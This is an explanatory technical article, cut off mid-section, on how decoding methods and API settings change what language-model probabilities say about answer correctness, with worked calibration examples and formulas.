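# How decoding strategies change what a language model's probabilities say about correctness

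## What a model's probabilities are, and what it means for them to track correctness

A language model is a computer program, trained on a large body of text, that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. When it answers a question, the answer's probability is sometimes a good measure of how far to trust it, in that answers with a probability of 90% are right nine times in ten. The model produces only probabilities, and a separate procedure, called the decoding method or decoder, uses them to produce an output text. It may search for a probable text, draw one at random, or draw many and take a vote. The choice of decoder changes how closely the resulting confidence follows the chance of being right.

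### Tokens, sequences and decoders

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one, and these probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the token probabilities of a text gives the probability of the whole. Take the question "What is the capital of France?" If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, and then gives 0.9 to the marker that ends the answer, the one-word answer "Paris" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the general formula is

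$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the output tokens before it. The product of the output tokens' probabilities is the sequence probability. Drawing each token at random with exactly these probabilities, without excluding any tokens, produces a sample from the model's own distribution over texts.

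Each factor is at most one, so sequence probabilities shrink with length. A hundred tokens with probability 0.95 each have a joint probability of about 0.006. Software therefore usually reports the logarithm. To compare outputs of different lengths, researchers often take the $T$-th root, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The hundred-token text then scores 0.95. This score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability of an event, so texts scoring 0.95 are not guaranteed to be right 95% of the time.

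Four decoders come up often. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, often after the user has changed the probabilities with settings such as temperature. Beam search tracks a fixed number of partial texts, extends them all at each step and keeps only the most probable results. Voting samples many outputs for the same question and returns the most common answer.

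### One answer, many wordings

A person who asks for the capital of France does not care whether the reply is "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use this example to separate the probability of a text from the probability of what the text means. If the three wordings have probabilities of 0.54, 0.20 and 0.16, the model gives the answer Paris 0.90, although no single text exceeds 0.54. Formally, let $B$ be a rule that maps each text $y$ to the answer it expresses. The answer probability of $a$ is then

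$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,B(y)=a} p(y \mid x).$$

An answer can be worded in too many ways to list, so in practice researchers sample a number of outputs, group them by meaning and count them. The fraction that gives a particular answer, called its vote share, estimates that answer's probability under whatever distribution the samples came from. Grouping by meaning requires judgement, and Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model for this, which reduces each long reply to a short standard answer.

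Splitting probability between wordings can change which answer ranks first. Suppose the right answer to a question is a computer, and the model gives "computer" 0.30, "PC" 0.25 and "television" 0.35. The most probable text is "television", which is wrong, even though the two wordings of the right answer total 0.55. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and pointed out that it also distorts multiple-choice tests, because wordings missing from the options still take up probability.

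A sequence's probability depends on both its content and its phrasing, and the two effects are hard to separate. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) compares "He went to the store" with "Cordelia went to the store". Both are good English, but a sound model should give the first a higher probability, because people write about some man or other far more often than about a Cordelia. A low sequence probability may therefore come from an unusual message, unusual phrasing of a common one, or length. It may also mean that the question has several good answers. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) makes this point about translation and summarisation, where a model can spread its probability over many acceptable outputs and leave little for the top one.

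### Calibration and ranking ability

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches observed accuracy, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Ranking ability is how well the score places right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its numerical scale. A score can have either property without the other.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Fifty of the questions are easy, and it gets 90% of those right. The other fifty are hard, and it gets half of those right. A score of 70% for every question is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. A second score gives the true probabilities, 90% for the easy questions and 50% for the hard ones. A third squares these probabilities, giving 81% and 25%. The squared score still puts the questions in the right order, but it is badly calibrated, because answers with a stated confidence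 of 25% are right half the time.

Four measures are in common use, and on this example they come out as follows.

| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every question | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 | 0 |
| True probabilities (90% or 50%) | 0 | 0.170 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| True probabilities squared (81% or 25%) | 0.170 | 0.205 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) tests calibration alone. One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps by bin size:

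$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For the squared score, the gaps are 9 and 25 percentage points, so its ECE is 0.17. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list two weaknesses of ECE: it depends on the choice of bins, which papers seldom justify, and it can be close to zero for a score that equals the overall accuracy on every question, as in the first row.

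The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and only the true probabilities minimise it, so it measures both properties at once. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. In the example, uncertainty about which answers are right contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Telling easy questions from hard ones (the resolution) subtracts 0.04, and the miscalibration caused by squaring the probabilities adds 0.035. The squared score's total is therefore 0.205, slightly better than the constant score's 0.21, although its ECE is far worse.

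AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with ties counting half. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged, which is why squaring makes no difference in the table. This makes it suitable for scores whose scale is doubtful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because models often misstate their confidence when prompted to put it into words, and because agreement among a few samples can take only a few values.

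Even the true probabilities reach an AUROC of only 0.74 here, because they don't separate right from wrong answers among the hard questions. Real scores do about as well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUROC clusters between 0.70 and 0.85. It also simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing that model's error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. With a well-calibrated model, a user can estimate how many answers are wrong but may have little idea which ones.

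The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) also tests ranking, and it works for graded quality, such as that of a translation, as well as for right and wrong. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) defines it through an imagined procedure in which a human expert takes over the model's answers one by one, least confident first, and corrects them. In the example the error rate starts at 30%. The fifty hard questions go to the expert first and contain 25 of the 30 errors, so halfway through the rate is down to 5%. Handing answers over in random order would lower the rate in a straight line, and a perfect order would clear all the errors after thirty answers. PRR is the area between the random line and the score's curve, divided by the area between the random line and the perfect curve:

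$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{AR_{\mathrm{uns}}}{AR_{\mathrm{orc}}} = \frac{0.050}{0.105} \approx 0.48.$$

A PRR of one is perfect, zero is no better than chance, and a negative value means the score is higher for worse answers. With plain right-or-wrong labels, PRR equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it adds no information beyond AUROC.

Published PRR values are not always comparable. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) gives the formula without the random baseline but reports negative values. A ratio of two positive areas cannot be negative, so the software evidently does subtract the baseline. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) stops the curve once 75% of the outputs have been rejected, on the grounds that nobody would reject them all.

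That last study also measured how much worse sequence probability tracks correctness when a question has several valid answers. It rewrote 539 questions so that each had a version with one correct answer and a version with several, such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. Averaged over five models, the PRR of sequence probability fell from 0.580 on the first kind to 0.417 on the second. Semantic entropy, which groups outputs by meaning, fell almost as much, from 0.589 to 0.429, because different correct answers also differ in meaning.

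Public reports on current models seldom include calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none gave calibration figures.

### What the probability is a probability of

All four measures compare a score with correctness, which raises the question of why a model's probabilities should relate to correctness at all. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that researchers conflate three distributions: the completion distribution (how often a text would occur in the data), the response distribution (how often a good respondent would give an answer), and the event distribution (how likely an event is in the world).

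In their example, a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, which is the event probability. Written accounts of coin tosses mention heads more often than it comes up, so a model continuing a story about the coin may produce "heads" 80% of the time, and would be correct to do so if its purpose is to reproduce the text. If the model is instead asked to predict the toss, guessing heads every time is right in 60% of cases, whereas guessing heads 60% of the time is right in only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). A model trained for accuracy should therefore give "heads" a probability of one. All three probabilities are right for their purpose, but only the 60% is the chance that the answer "heads" is correct.

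The wording of a prompt alone can change a model's distribution from one kind to another. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often writers use "are" next. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, and "are" is the most frequent, its probability should be close to one.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) gave GPT-4o a sentence about someone drawing a marble without looking from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The model put 99.7% on "red", although the chance of drawing red is about 50%. The paper counts this as a failure because it explicitly assumes that a model's probabilities should follow the numbers in the text. On Wagner and Abend's view, this is roughly what one should expect from a system built to give the best single answer.

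The level of agreement among judges can understate or overstate the chance that an answer is right. If 60% of a large group of independent judges give the same answer, and their mistakes are random noise, that answer is almost certainly right. If they share a misconception, its chance of being right may be far below 60%.

Wagner and Abend conclude that we should not read a model's probability of generating an answer as its confidence in that answer. They find it unsurprising that post-trained models (those that developers have tuned further, to follow instructions or to earn rewards) are badly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard this poor calibration as damage that developers should measure and repair. The disagreement is about what the probabilities ought to be, and researchers can measure them without settling it. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration and found that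 base models, which have only learned to predict text, often give answer probabilities close to their accuracy. So Wagner and Abend's argument shows that calibration needs testing for each model and prompt, but not that a given model will be badly calibrated.

### Why matching the training text is not enough

Pretraining fits a model's probabilities to text as closely as possible, so they reflect what people write, which can differ from what is true. Wagner and Abend mention that models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers leave out the colour when it is yellow. They also imagine a model that matches public opinion on the shape of the Earth perfectly, and so says in one conversation out of ten, perhaps with full confidence, that the Earth is flat.

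In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested the effect of frequency under controlled conditions. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability given to it and every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that merely copied frequencies would score 50%. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the correct ones got between 43.5% and 48.8%, and much of the shortfall arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0%, while the smaller ones showed no preference for it. The main result is that training on text removes some random errors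 but reproduces consistent ones, though these models were tiny by commercial standards and did somewhat favor correct solutions over one false rule of a different design.

Clean data would not entirely fix this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a well-trained base model will make certain errors even if its training text contains none. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid when its probability exceeds a threshold, and show that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate. For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, no classifier can do well on people who barely appear in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that perfectly copied an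 error-free source would avoid these errors, but learning to do so would take a prohibitive amount of text.

A well-calibrated model can still make errors of this sort. A model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are calibrated, but whichever date the decoder outputs is almost certainly wrong. Greedy decoding outputs one of these dates in the same form as a date that appears a thousand times in the training text, and only the low probability distinguishes the two.

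## Finding out which distribution an answer was drawn from

An answer's probability can come from either the model's own distribution or the sampling distribution, which the decoder draws from after settings such as temperature have changed the token probabilities. An answer with a probability of 60% under the model's own distribution can have a probability of 36% or 100% under the sampling distribution, so anyone comparing confidence with accuracy first needs to know which distribution the probability comes from.

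### How the settings change token probabilities

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) describes each decoding step as choosing a distribution over the next token. The decoder then draws a token from this distribution or takes the most probable one. Greedy decoding is the special case in which one token gets all the probability. Below, $p(v \mid s)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ after the text $s$ (the prompt plus any output so far), and $q(v \mid s)$ is the probability the decoder uses.

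Temperature, written $\tau$, raises every token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$q_\tau(v \mid s) = \frac{p(v \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{Z_\tau(s)}, \qquad Z_\tau(s) = \sum_{u} p(u \mid s)^{1/\tau}.$$

A temperature of one leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the tokens that were already probable, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Temperatures above one make the probabilities more equal.

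Truncation removes improbable tokens altogether. The usual motive, according to Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding for Language Models*, is the intuition that only a few tokens are really plausible at each point and that the rest of the model's probabilities are noise. The decoder chooses an allowed set $A(s)$, gives every other token a probability of zero, and rescales what remains:

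$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{p(v \mid s)}{Z(s)} \ \text{ for } v \in A(s), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{u \in A(s)} p(u \mid s).$$

Here $Z(s)$ is the share of the model's probability that survives the cut. The common methods differ only in the allowed set:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the total reaches a chosen value $P$.
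- Minimum-probability truncation (min-p) keeps each token whose probability is at least a fraction $m$ of the top token's, so $A(s) = \{v : p(v \mid s) \ge m \cdot \max_u p(u \mid s)\}$.

Suppose the five possible next tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. Top-k with $k = 2$ keeps the first two, so the total probability of the kept tokens, $Z$, is 0.80. Top-p at 0.85 keeps the first three, because the first two add up to less than 0.85, and $Z$ is 0.90. Min-p at 0.1 has a threshold of $0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.05$, so it keeps the first four and $Z$ is 0.96.

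### Rescaling at every step

Multiplying these token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text $y$ under the decoder. With $s_t$ for the prompt and the output before token $t$, the results for truncation and for temperature are

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} Z(s_t)}, \qquad q_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_\tau(s_t)}.$$

The first formula holds if every token of the text was in its allowed set; otherwise the text has probability zero. Both numerators depend only on the sequence probability, but the denominators depend on every prefix of the text, so two texts with the same sequence probability can have quite different probabilities of being drawn.

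Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, call this effect local normalisation distortion and illustrate it with the opening "The cat sat on" and top-k sampling with $k = 2$. The decoder keeps two first words, "a" (0.1) and "the" (0.3). The two most probable next words have a combined probability of 20% after "a" and 80% after "the". The text "The cat sat on a fence" has a sequence probability of 0.01, and the four texts the decoder can produce have a total of 0.26. Dividing once by that total would give the "fence" text a probability of 0.038. Rescaling at each step gives it 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, more than three times as much, because the decoder scales up the two words kept after "a" from a combined 20% to 100%.

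To measure the distortion in real models, Kempton and Burrell compared the probabilities of randomly chosen texts under ordinary decoders and under versions that normalise once over complete texts. The difference was large for top-k and temperature but much smaller for top-p. One reason may be that top-p keeps at least a share $P$ of the probability at each step, whereas top-k can cut almost all of it when the model spreads its probability widely. At a top-p of 0.95, each step raises a surviving text's probability by at most about 5%, but over a hundred tokens these increases could multiply it by as much as 169. Kempton and Burrell also argue that the distortion fully explains why top-k gives a worse trade-off between quality and diversity than top-p. People had usually attributed this to top-k's choice of tokens.

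The power distribution avoids the path-dependent factor. It raises the probability of each complete text to a power $\alpha$ and normalises once, over all texts. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, define it as

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{C_\alpha(x)}, \qquad C_\alpha(x) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha.$$

If one text is three times as probable as another under the model, it is nine times as probable under the power distribution with $\alpha = 2$, whatever tokens the two contain. Sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$ looks similar, since it also raises token probabilities to the power $\alpha$. Dividing one formula by the other shows how they differ:

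$$\frac{\pi_\alpha(y \mid x)}{q_{1/\alpha}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_{1/\alpha}(s_t)}{C_\alpha(x)}.$$

Each factor in the product is close to one when the model is nearly sure of the next token and small when it is unsure. The power distribution therefore gives less probability than temperature sampling does to texts with uncertain steps. In a two-token example by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, texts that begin with an uncertain token have probability 0.308 at temperature 0.5 and 0.213 under the power distribution with $\alpha = 2$.

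No one can compute $C_\alpha(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible text. Even the next token's probability under the power distribution depends on everything that could follow it. Samplers therefore approximate the distribution, for instance by generating 16 candidate answers in parallel, discarding those with low weights and copying those with high ones. People use these samplers anyway because they improve accuracy on reasoning problems. Such a system can compute exactly how much more probable one text is than another under the power distribution, but not the exact probability of either.

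### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model answers with just "Sydney" with probability 0.40. With probability 0.60, its first token is "Canberra", the right answer, followed by one of four equally likely continuations: an immediate end, a full stop, ", of course" or "is the capital of Australia". Each of these four wordings has a sequence probability of 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15.

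At temperature 0.5, the decoder squares the token probabilities. The first token is then "Canberra" with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. The four continuations are equally likely before and after squaring, so the split into wordings doesn't reduce Canberra's probability. The power distribution with exponent 2 squares the probabilities of complete texts instead. "Sydney" gets 0.16 and the four Canberra texts get 0.0225 each, or 0.09 together. Dividing by the total of 0.25 gives Canberra a share of 0.36 and Sydney 0.64.

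In the last column of the table, the four Canberra wordings now begin with different tokens, as "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" would. The model still gives every text the same probability as before, including 0.15 for each Canberra wording.

| Decoder | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra, if its wordings begin differently |
|---|---|---|---|
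| Model's own distribution | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Top-k, $k = 2$ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Min-p 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Power distribution, exponent 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Greedy decoding | | returned | not returned |
| Beam search, width 2 | returned | | not returned |

When the Canberra wordings all begin with "Canberra", top-p at 0.5 removes Sydney because that token alone reaches the 0.5 target. When the wordings begin differently, "Sydney" is the most probable first token and top-p adds only one of the Canberra wordings, so Canberra's share is 0.15 / 0.55 = 0.27. Among the sampling methods, only drawing from the model's own distribution or from the power distribution gives Canberra the same share in both columns.

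Greedy decoding returns Canberra in the original version because it compares 0.60 with 0.40 at the first step and doesn't revisit that choice. Beam search of width 2, without length correction, keeps both cities at the first step. At the second step, it compares the complete text "Sydney", at 0.40, with the Canberra wordings, at 0.15 each, and returns Sydney. Greedy decoding always produces the same output (ties aside), so repeating it a hundred times would give Canberra a vote share of 100%, which doesn't measure the 60% probability the model assigns to Canberra.

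### Raw and processed log-probabilities

Software calculates raw log-probabilities from the model's unaltered output, and processed log-probabilities after applying temperature, truncation and other adjustments. Adding up the raw values over a text gives its log-probability under the model's own distribution, while adding up the processed values gives its log-probability under the sampling distribution. With top-p at 0.5, a Canberra wording from the example would have a raw probability of 0.15 and a processed probability of 0.50, because top-p keeps only two of the four continuations at the second step.

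vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, returns raw log-probabilities by default. Its option `--logprobs-mode` has four settings: raw or processed, and in each case log-probabilities or logits, the model's scores before their conversion to probabilities. The default has changed over time. A comment in the code of the vLLM sampler notes that the previous version took log-probabilities after penalties and temperature. The same request could therefore return a differently defined confidence after an upgrade, without any change to the model or the settings.

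The sampler's documentation also gives the order of operations. After saving the raw values, the sampler applies any list of allowed tokens, then banned words, biases on particular tokens, and penalties for repetition. Greedy decoding picks its token at this point, so a repetition penalty can change even a greedy answer. For random sampling, the sampler then applies temperature, min-p, and finally top-k and top-p. Because temperature is applied before top-p, it can change which tokens top-p keeps. With a top-p of 0.65, "Canberra" at 0.60 doesn't reach the threshold alone, so "Sydney" stays in. A temperature of 0.5 raises "Canberra" to 0.69, and "Sydney" drops out.

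Transformers, the other common open-source library, makes the same distinction under different names. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* defines `scores` as processed and `logits` as unprocessed. Neither has been converted to probabilities, so the user still has to apply a softmax, which exponentiates the values and rescales them to add up to one. A reply in the forum thread *Obtain raw logits before decoding scaling is applied* recommends setting `output_logits=True` to get the unprocessed values.

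The defaults in Hugging Face's Transformers library can change the distribution without the user's knowledge. The library reads temperature, top-k and top-p from a configuration file that comes with the model. If the file has no value for top-k, the library sets it to 50, so sampling at temperature 1 may still exclude all but the 50 most likely tokens. To sample from the model's own distribution, a user has to set the temperature to 1 and explicitly turn off every form of truncation.

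A record of each answer should therefore include the model and software versions, the full prompt, temperature, all truncation settings, any penalties or token biases, and whether the log-probabilities are raw. If the documentation doesn't make clear whether they are raw, the user can send the same prompt at temperatures 1 and 0.5 and compare the log-probabilities of the first token. For "Canberra" in the example, a raw value would stay at −0.51, while a processed value would rise to −0.37 at the lower temperature. An unchanged value could also mean that the interface ignored the temperature, so it helps to check that the answers vary less at the lower setting.

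Raw values come from the model's current distribution, which training may already have sharpened. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained models to imitate the power distribution in a single pass, without a special sampler. They then estimated the exponent each model had learned by plotting its token log-probabilities against those of the model it started from. A slope of one means no sharpening, and the slopes ranged from 1.19 to 2.02 depending on one training setting. Sampling from such a model at temperature 1 gives something closer to the original model at a lower temperature, which can't be seen from the decoder settings.

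### What commercial interfaces still offer

By late 2026, several of the main commercial models no longer let users see log-probabilities or choose a temperature. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, accepts no custom temperature or top-p and returns no log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that developers must also remove these settings for the rest of the GPT-6 family unless reasoning effort is "none", meaning that the model answers without reasoning first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", which implies that they still accept the settings in that mode, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow it. The changelog's entry for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November, mentions neither temperature nor log-probabilities.

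Log-probabilities from the "none" mode are a poor substitute for a reasoning model's confidence, because an answer written without reasoning comes from a different distribution. Even when an interface returns log-probabilities after reasoning, they depend on that reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to Canberra in 60% of runs and to Sydney in the rest, and it then writes whichever city it reached with a token probability of 0.99. Only repeated runs would reveal the 60%.

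Google's newer models also seem to have stopped returning log-probabilities, though the evidence comes from users. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported in August 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, while the older 2.5 Flash still did. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user posted an error message that the model does not support them. The user had received log-probabilities from the same preview models until that day.

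According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, users of that Anthropic model on Amazon's cloud service must leave temperature unset or set it to 1.0, and leave top-p unset or set it to 0.99. They cannot set top-k. These limits give users less control but make the sampling distribution easier to identify. Unless the provider makes further changes, repeated answers come from something very close to the model's own distribution, including its reasoning.

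A request can also return an answer without everything the user asked for being applied or returned. OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that it ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5. A study that varied the temperature there would be comparing identical settings. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user found that one form of request to GPT-5.1 returned a normal answer with no log-probabilities, while another form returned them. Researchers should therefore record what came back as well as what they requested.

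There are two ways to estimate probabilities that an interface hides. *Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias* (Plaud et al., 2026) describes one, which uses a setting that adds a chosen number $b$ to one token's score. This multiplies the token's odds against any other token by $e^b$. Suppose a model must choose between "yes" and "no", and $b$ is added to the score of "no". If greedy decoding still returns "yes", the model's original probability of "yes" was at least $e^b/(1+e^b)$. Testing one such threshold takes one query per question, provided the interface offers this setting.

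The other way is to count answers. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a paper on protecting exercises against AI cheating, does this when reported probabilities do not match how often the interface returns each answer. It calls the interface $K$ times, takes the fraction of calls that return a given answer, and uses the binomial distribution to calculate a lower bound on that answer's true probability. The paper's main results use 30 calls. If all 30 return the same answer, the 95% lower bound is $0.05^{1/30}$, or about 0.905, so 30 calls cannot distinguish an answer the model gives 92% of the time from one it always gives. Like any vote share, the fraction describes the distribution the answers were drawn from, including the effect of any hidden settings, as long as those settings stay the same between calls.

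### Forced output formats

Many applications force a model to answer in a fixed form, such as a single letter or a JSON record. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the format. This is truncation with a different allowed set, so Kempton and Burrell's formula applies unchanged. Top-k and top-p always keep the most probable token, but a format rule may remove it and leave only tokens that hold very little of the model's probability.

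In the version of the Australian example where the wordings begin differently, suppose the format allows only the name of a city. This rules out "It's Canberra" and the two longer sentences. The permitted first tokens are "Sydney" at 0.40 and "Canberra" at 0.15, which the decoder rescales to 0.73 and 0.27. The rule restricts only the wording, but it cuts the right answer's share from 60% to 27% because most of Canberra's probability was on wordings it forbids. Rescaling once over complete texts would not help here, because those wordings would still be excluded.

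Raw log-probabilities make this visible, because the raw probabilities of the permitted tokens add up to $Z(s)$, in this case 0.55. If $Z(s)$ is close to one, the model would have kept to the format anyway and the rule has changed little. A low value means that the rescaled confidence is based on a small part of the distribution. Processed probabilities can't be used to detect this problem because they always add up to one.

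Asking for the format in the prompt changes the prompt $x$, and with it the model's own distribution, but blocks no tokens. The model may then move probability from "It's Canberra" to "Canberra" without changing the answer's total probability. For some models this is the main option left. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Fable 5.1, the interface rejects requests that write the beginning of the model's reply or force it to call a tool. The guide recommends using instructions in the system prompt instead of writing the beginning of the reply.

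### Combining token scores

A user who has the raw log-probability of every token in an answer must still choose how to combine them into one confidence. The table shows the results of five common methods for texts from the original Australian example. The end marker counts as a token, and every token after the second is assumed to have a probability of 1.

| Text | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Minimum | First token |
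|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Canberra" | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The product is the sequence probability, which shrinks with length and so favours short texts. The geometric mean can instead favour longer texts that contain predictable tokens. Five such tokens lift the long Canberra text from 0.39 to 0.76, although both wordings give the same answer and are equally probable. A model that repeats the question before answering would get a higher confidence score in the same way. The arithmetic mean shares this bias and is also less sensitive to a single very improbable token, which may contain the error.

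Padding does not affect the minimum token probability, but a longer text has more chances to include an improbable token, so the minimum tends to fall with length, though less steeply than the product. In the example, the minimum is 0.25, the probability of a wording choice that has no bearing on which city is right. The first token's probability does not depend on length. Here it equals Canberra's answer probability of 0.60, because the first token settles the answer. For "The capital is Canberra", it would be the probability of starting with "The".

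The choice of method matters a good deal in practice. In *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, Sneiderman (2026) tested these five methods on answers of several tokens. Switching between them changed the expected calibration error by 0.15 to 0.29, depending on the model. For comparison, the best and worst of the 11 models he tested on multiple-choice questions had errors of 0.066 and 0.564.

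Sneiderman originally set out to study a different problem, in a paper then called *Calibration Under API Logprob Truncation*. APIs that return log-probabilities usually list only the most probable tokens at each position. OpenAI's lists 20, out of a vocabulary of about 200,000. Unlike top-k sampling, this truncation shortens the list the API returns without affecting which tokens the decoder draws. Sneiderman ran four models on his own hardware, collected log-probabilities for up to about 99,000 tokens per position, and recalculated calibration using only the top few.

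The missing tokens made no practical difference for multiple-choice questions. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, apparently the later version of that paper, reports a change in expected calibration error of at most 0.00006. It used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a margin fixed in advance, here 0.02. The result makes sense because the few answer letters are nearly always among the top tokens.

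The 20 listed tokens covered less of the probability in open-ended text, where they left out more than 1% at about one position in five. This distorts measures that need the whole distribution, such as entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability). It also makes it impossible to calculate $Z_\tau$ exactly, so a user cannot fully convert raw values into probabilities at another temperature. The five methods in the table need only the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, which vLLM returns even for tokens outside the top 20.

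## Measuring confidence from the model's unaltered samples

None of these ways of combining token scores reliably gives the total probability of an answer that has several wordings. Repeated sampling estimates that total directly. It needs no log-probabilities, so it also works with interfaces that hide them, as long as they sample at temperature 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the same question to the model many times at temperature 1, with top-k, top-p and min-p turned off.
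2. Group the outputs by the answer they express.
3. Return the answer with the largest group.
4. Report that group's share of the samples as the confidence.

If 31 of 50 samples answer "Canberra" in any wording, 17 answer "Sydney" and two answer "Melbourne", the procedure returns Canberra with a confidence of 62%. People also use this vote to get more accurate answers, but this section uses the winning answer's share to measure confidence.

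Grouping is easy when the answer is a number, because software can extract it and compare strings. For other answers, Nakkiran and colleagues used the second model, which also shortened the replies, to check whether two answers agreed, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" went in the same group. Wrongly splitting one answer into two groups lowers the confidence, and wrongly merging two different answers raises it.

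### How many samples to draw

If the answer's true probability is $p$, its share among $n$ samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The table gives this error for two values of $p$. The last two columns show the effect of competing answers, first for the Australian example, where Canberra has 60% and Sydney 40%, and then for a question with two answers at exactly 50% each.

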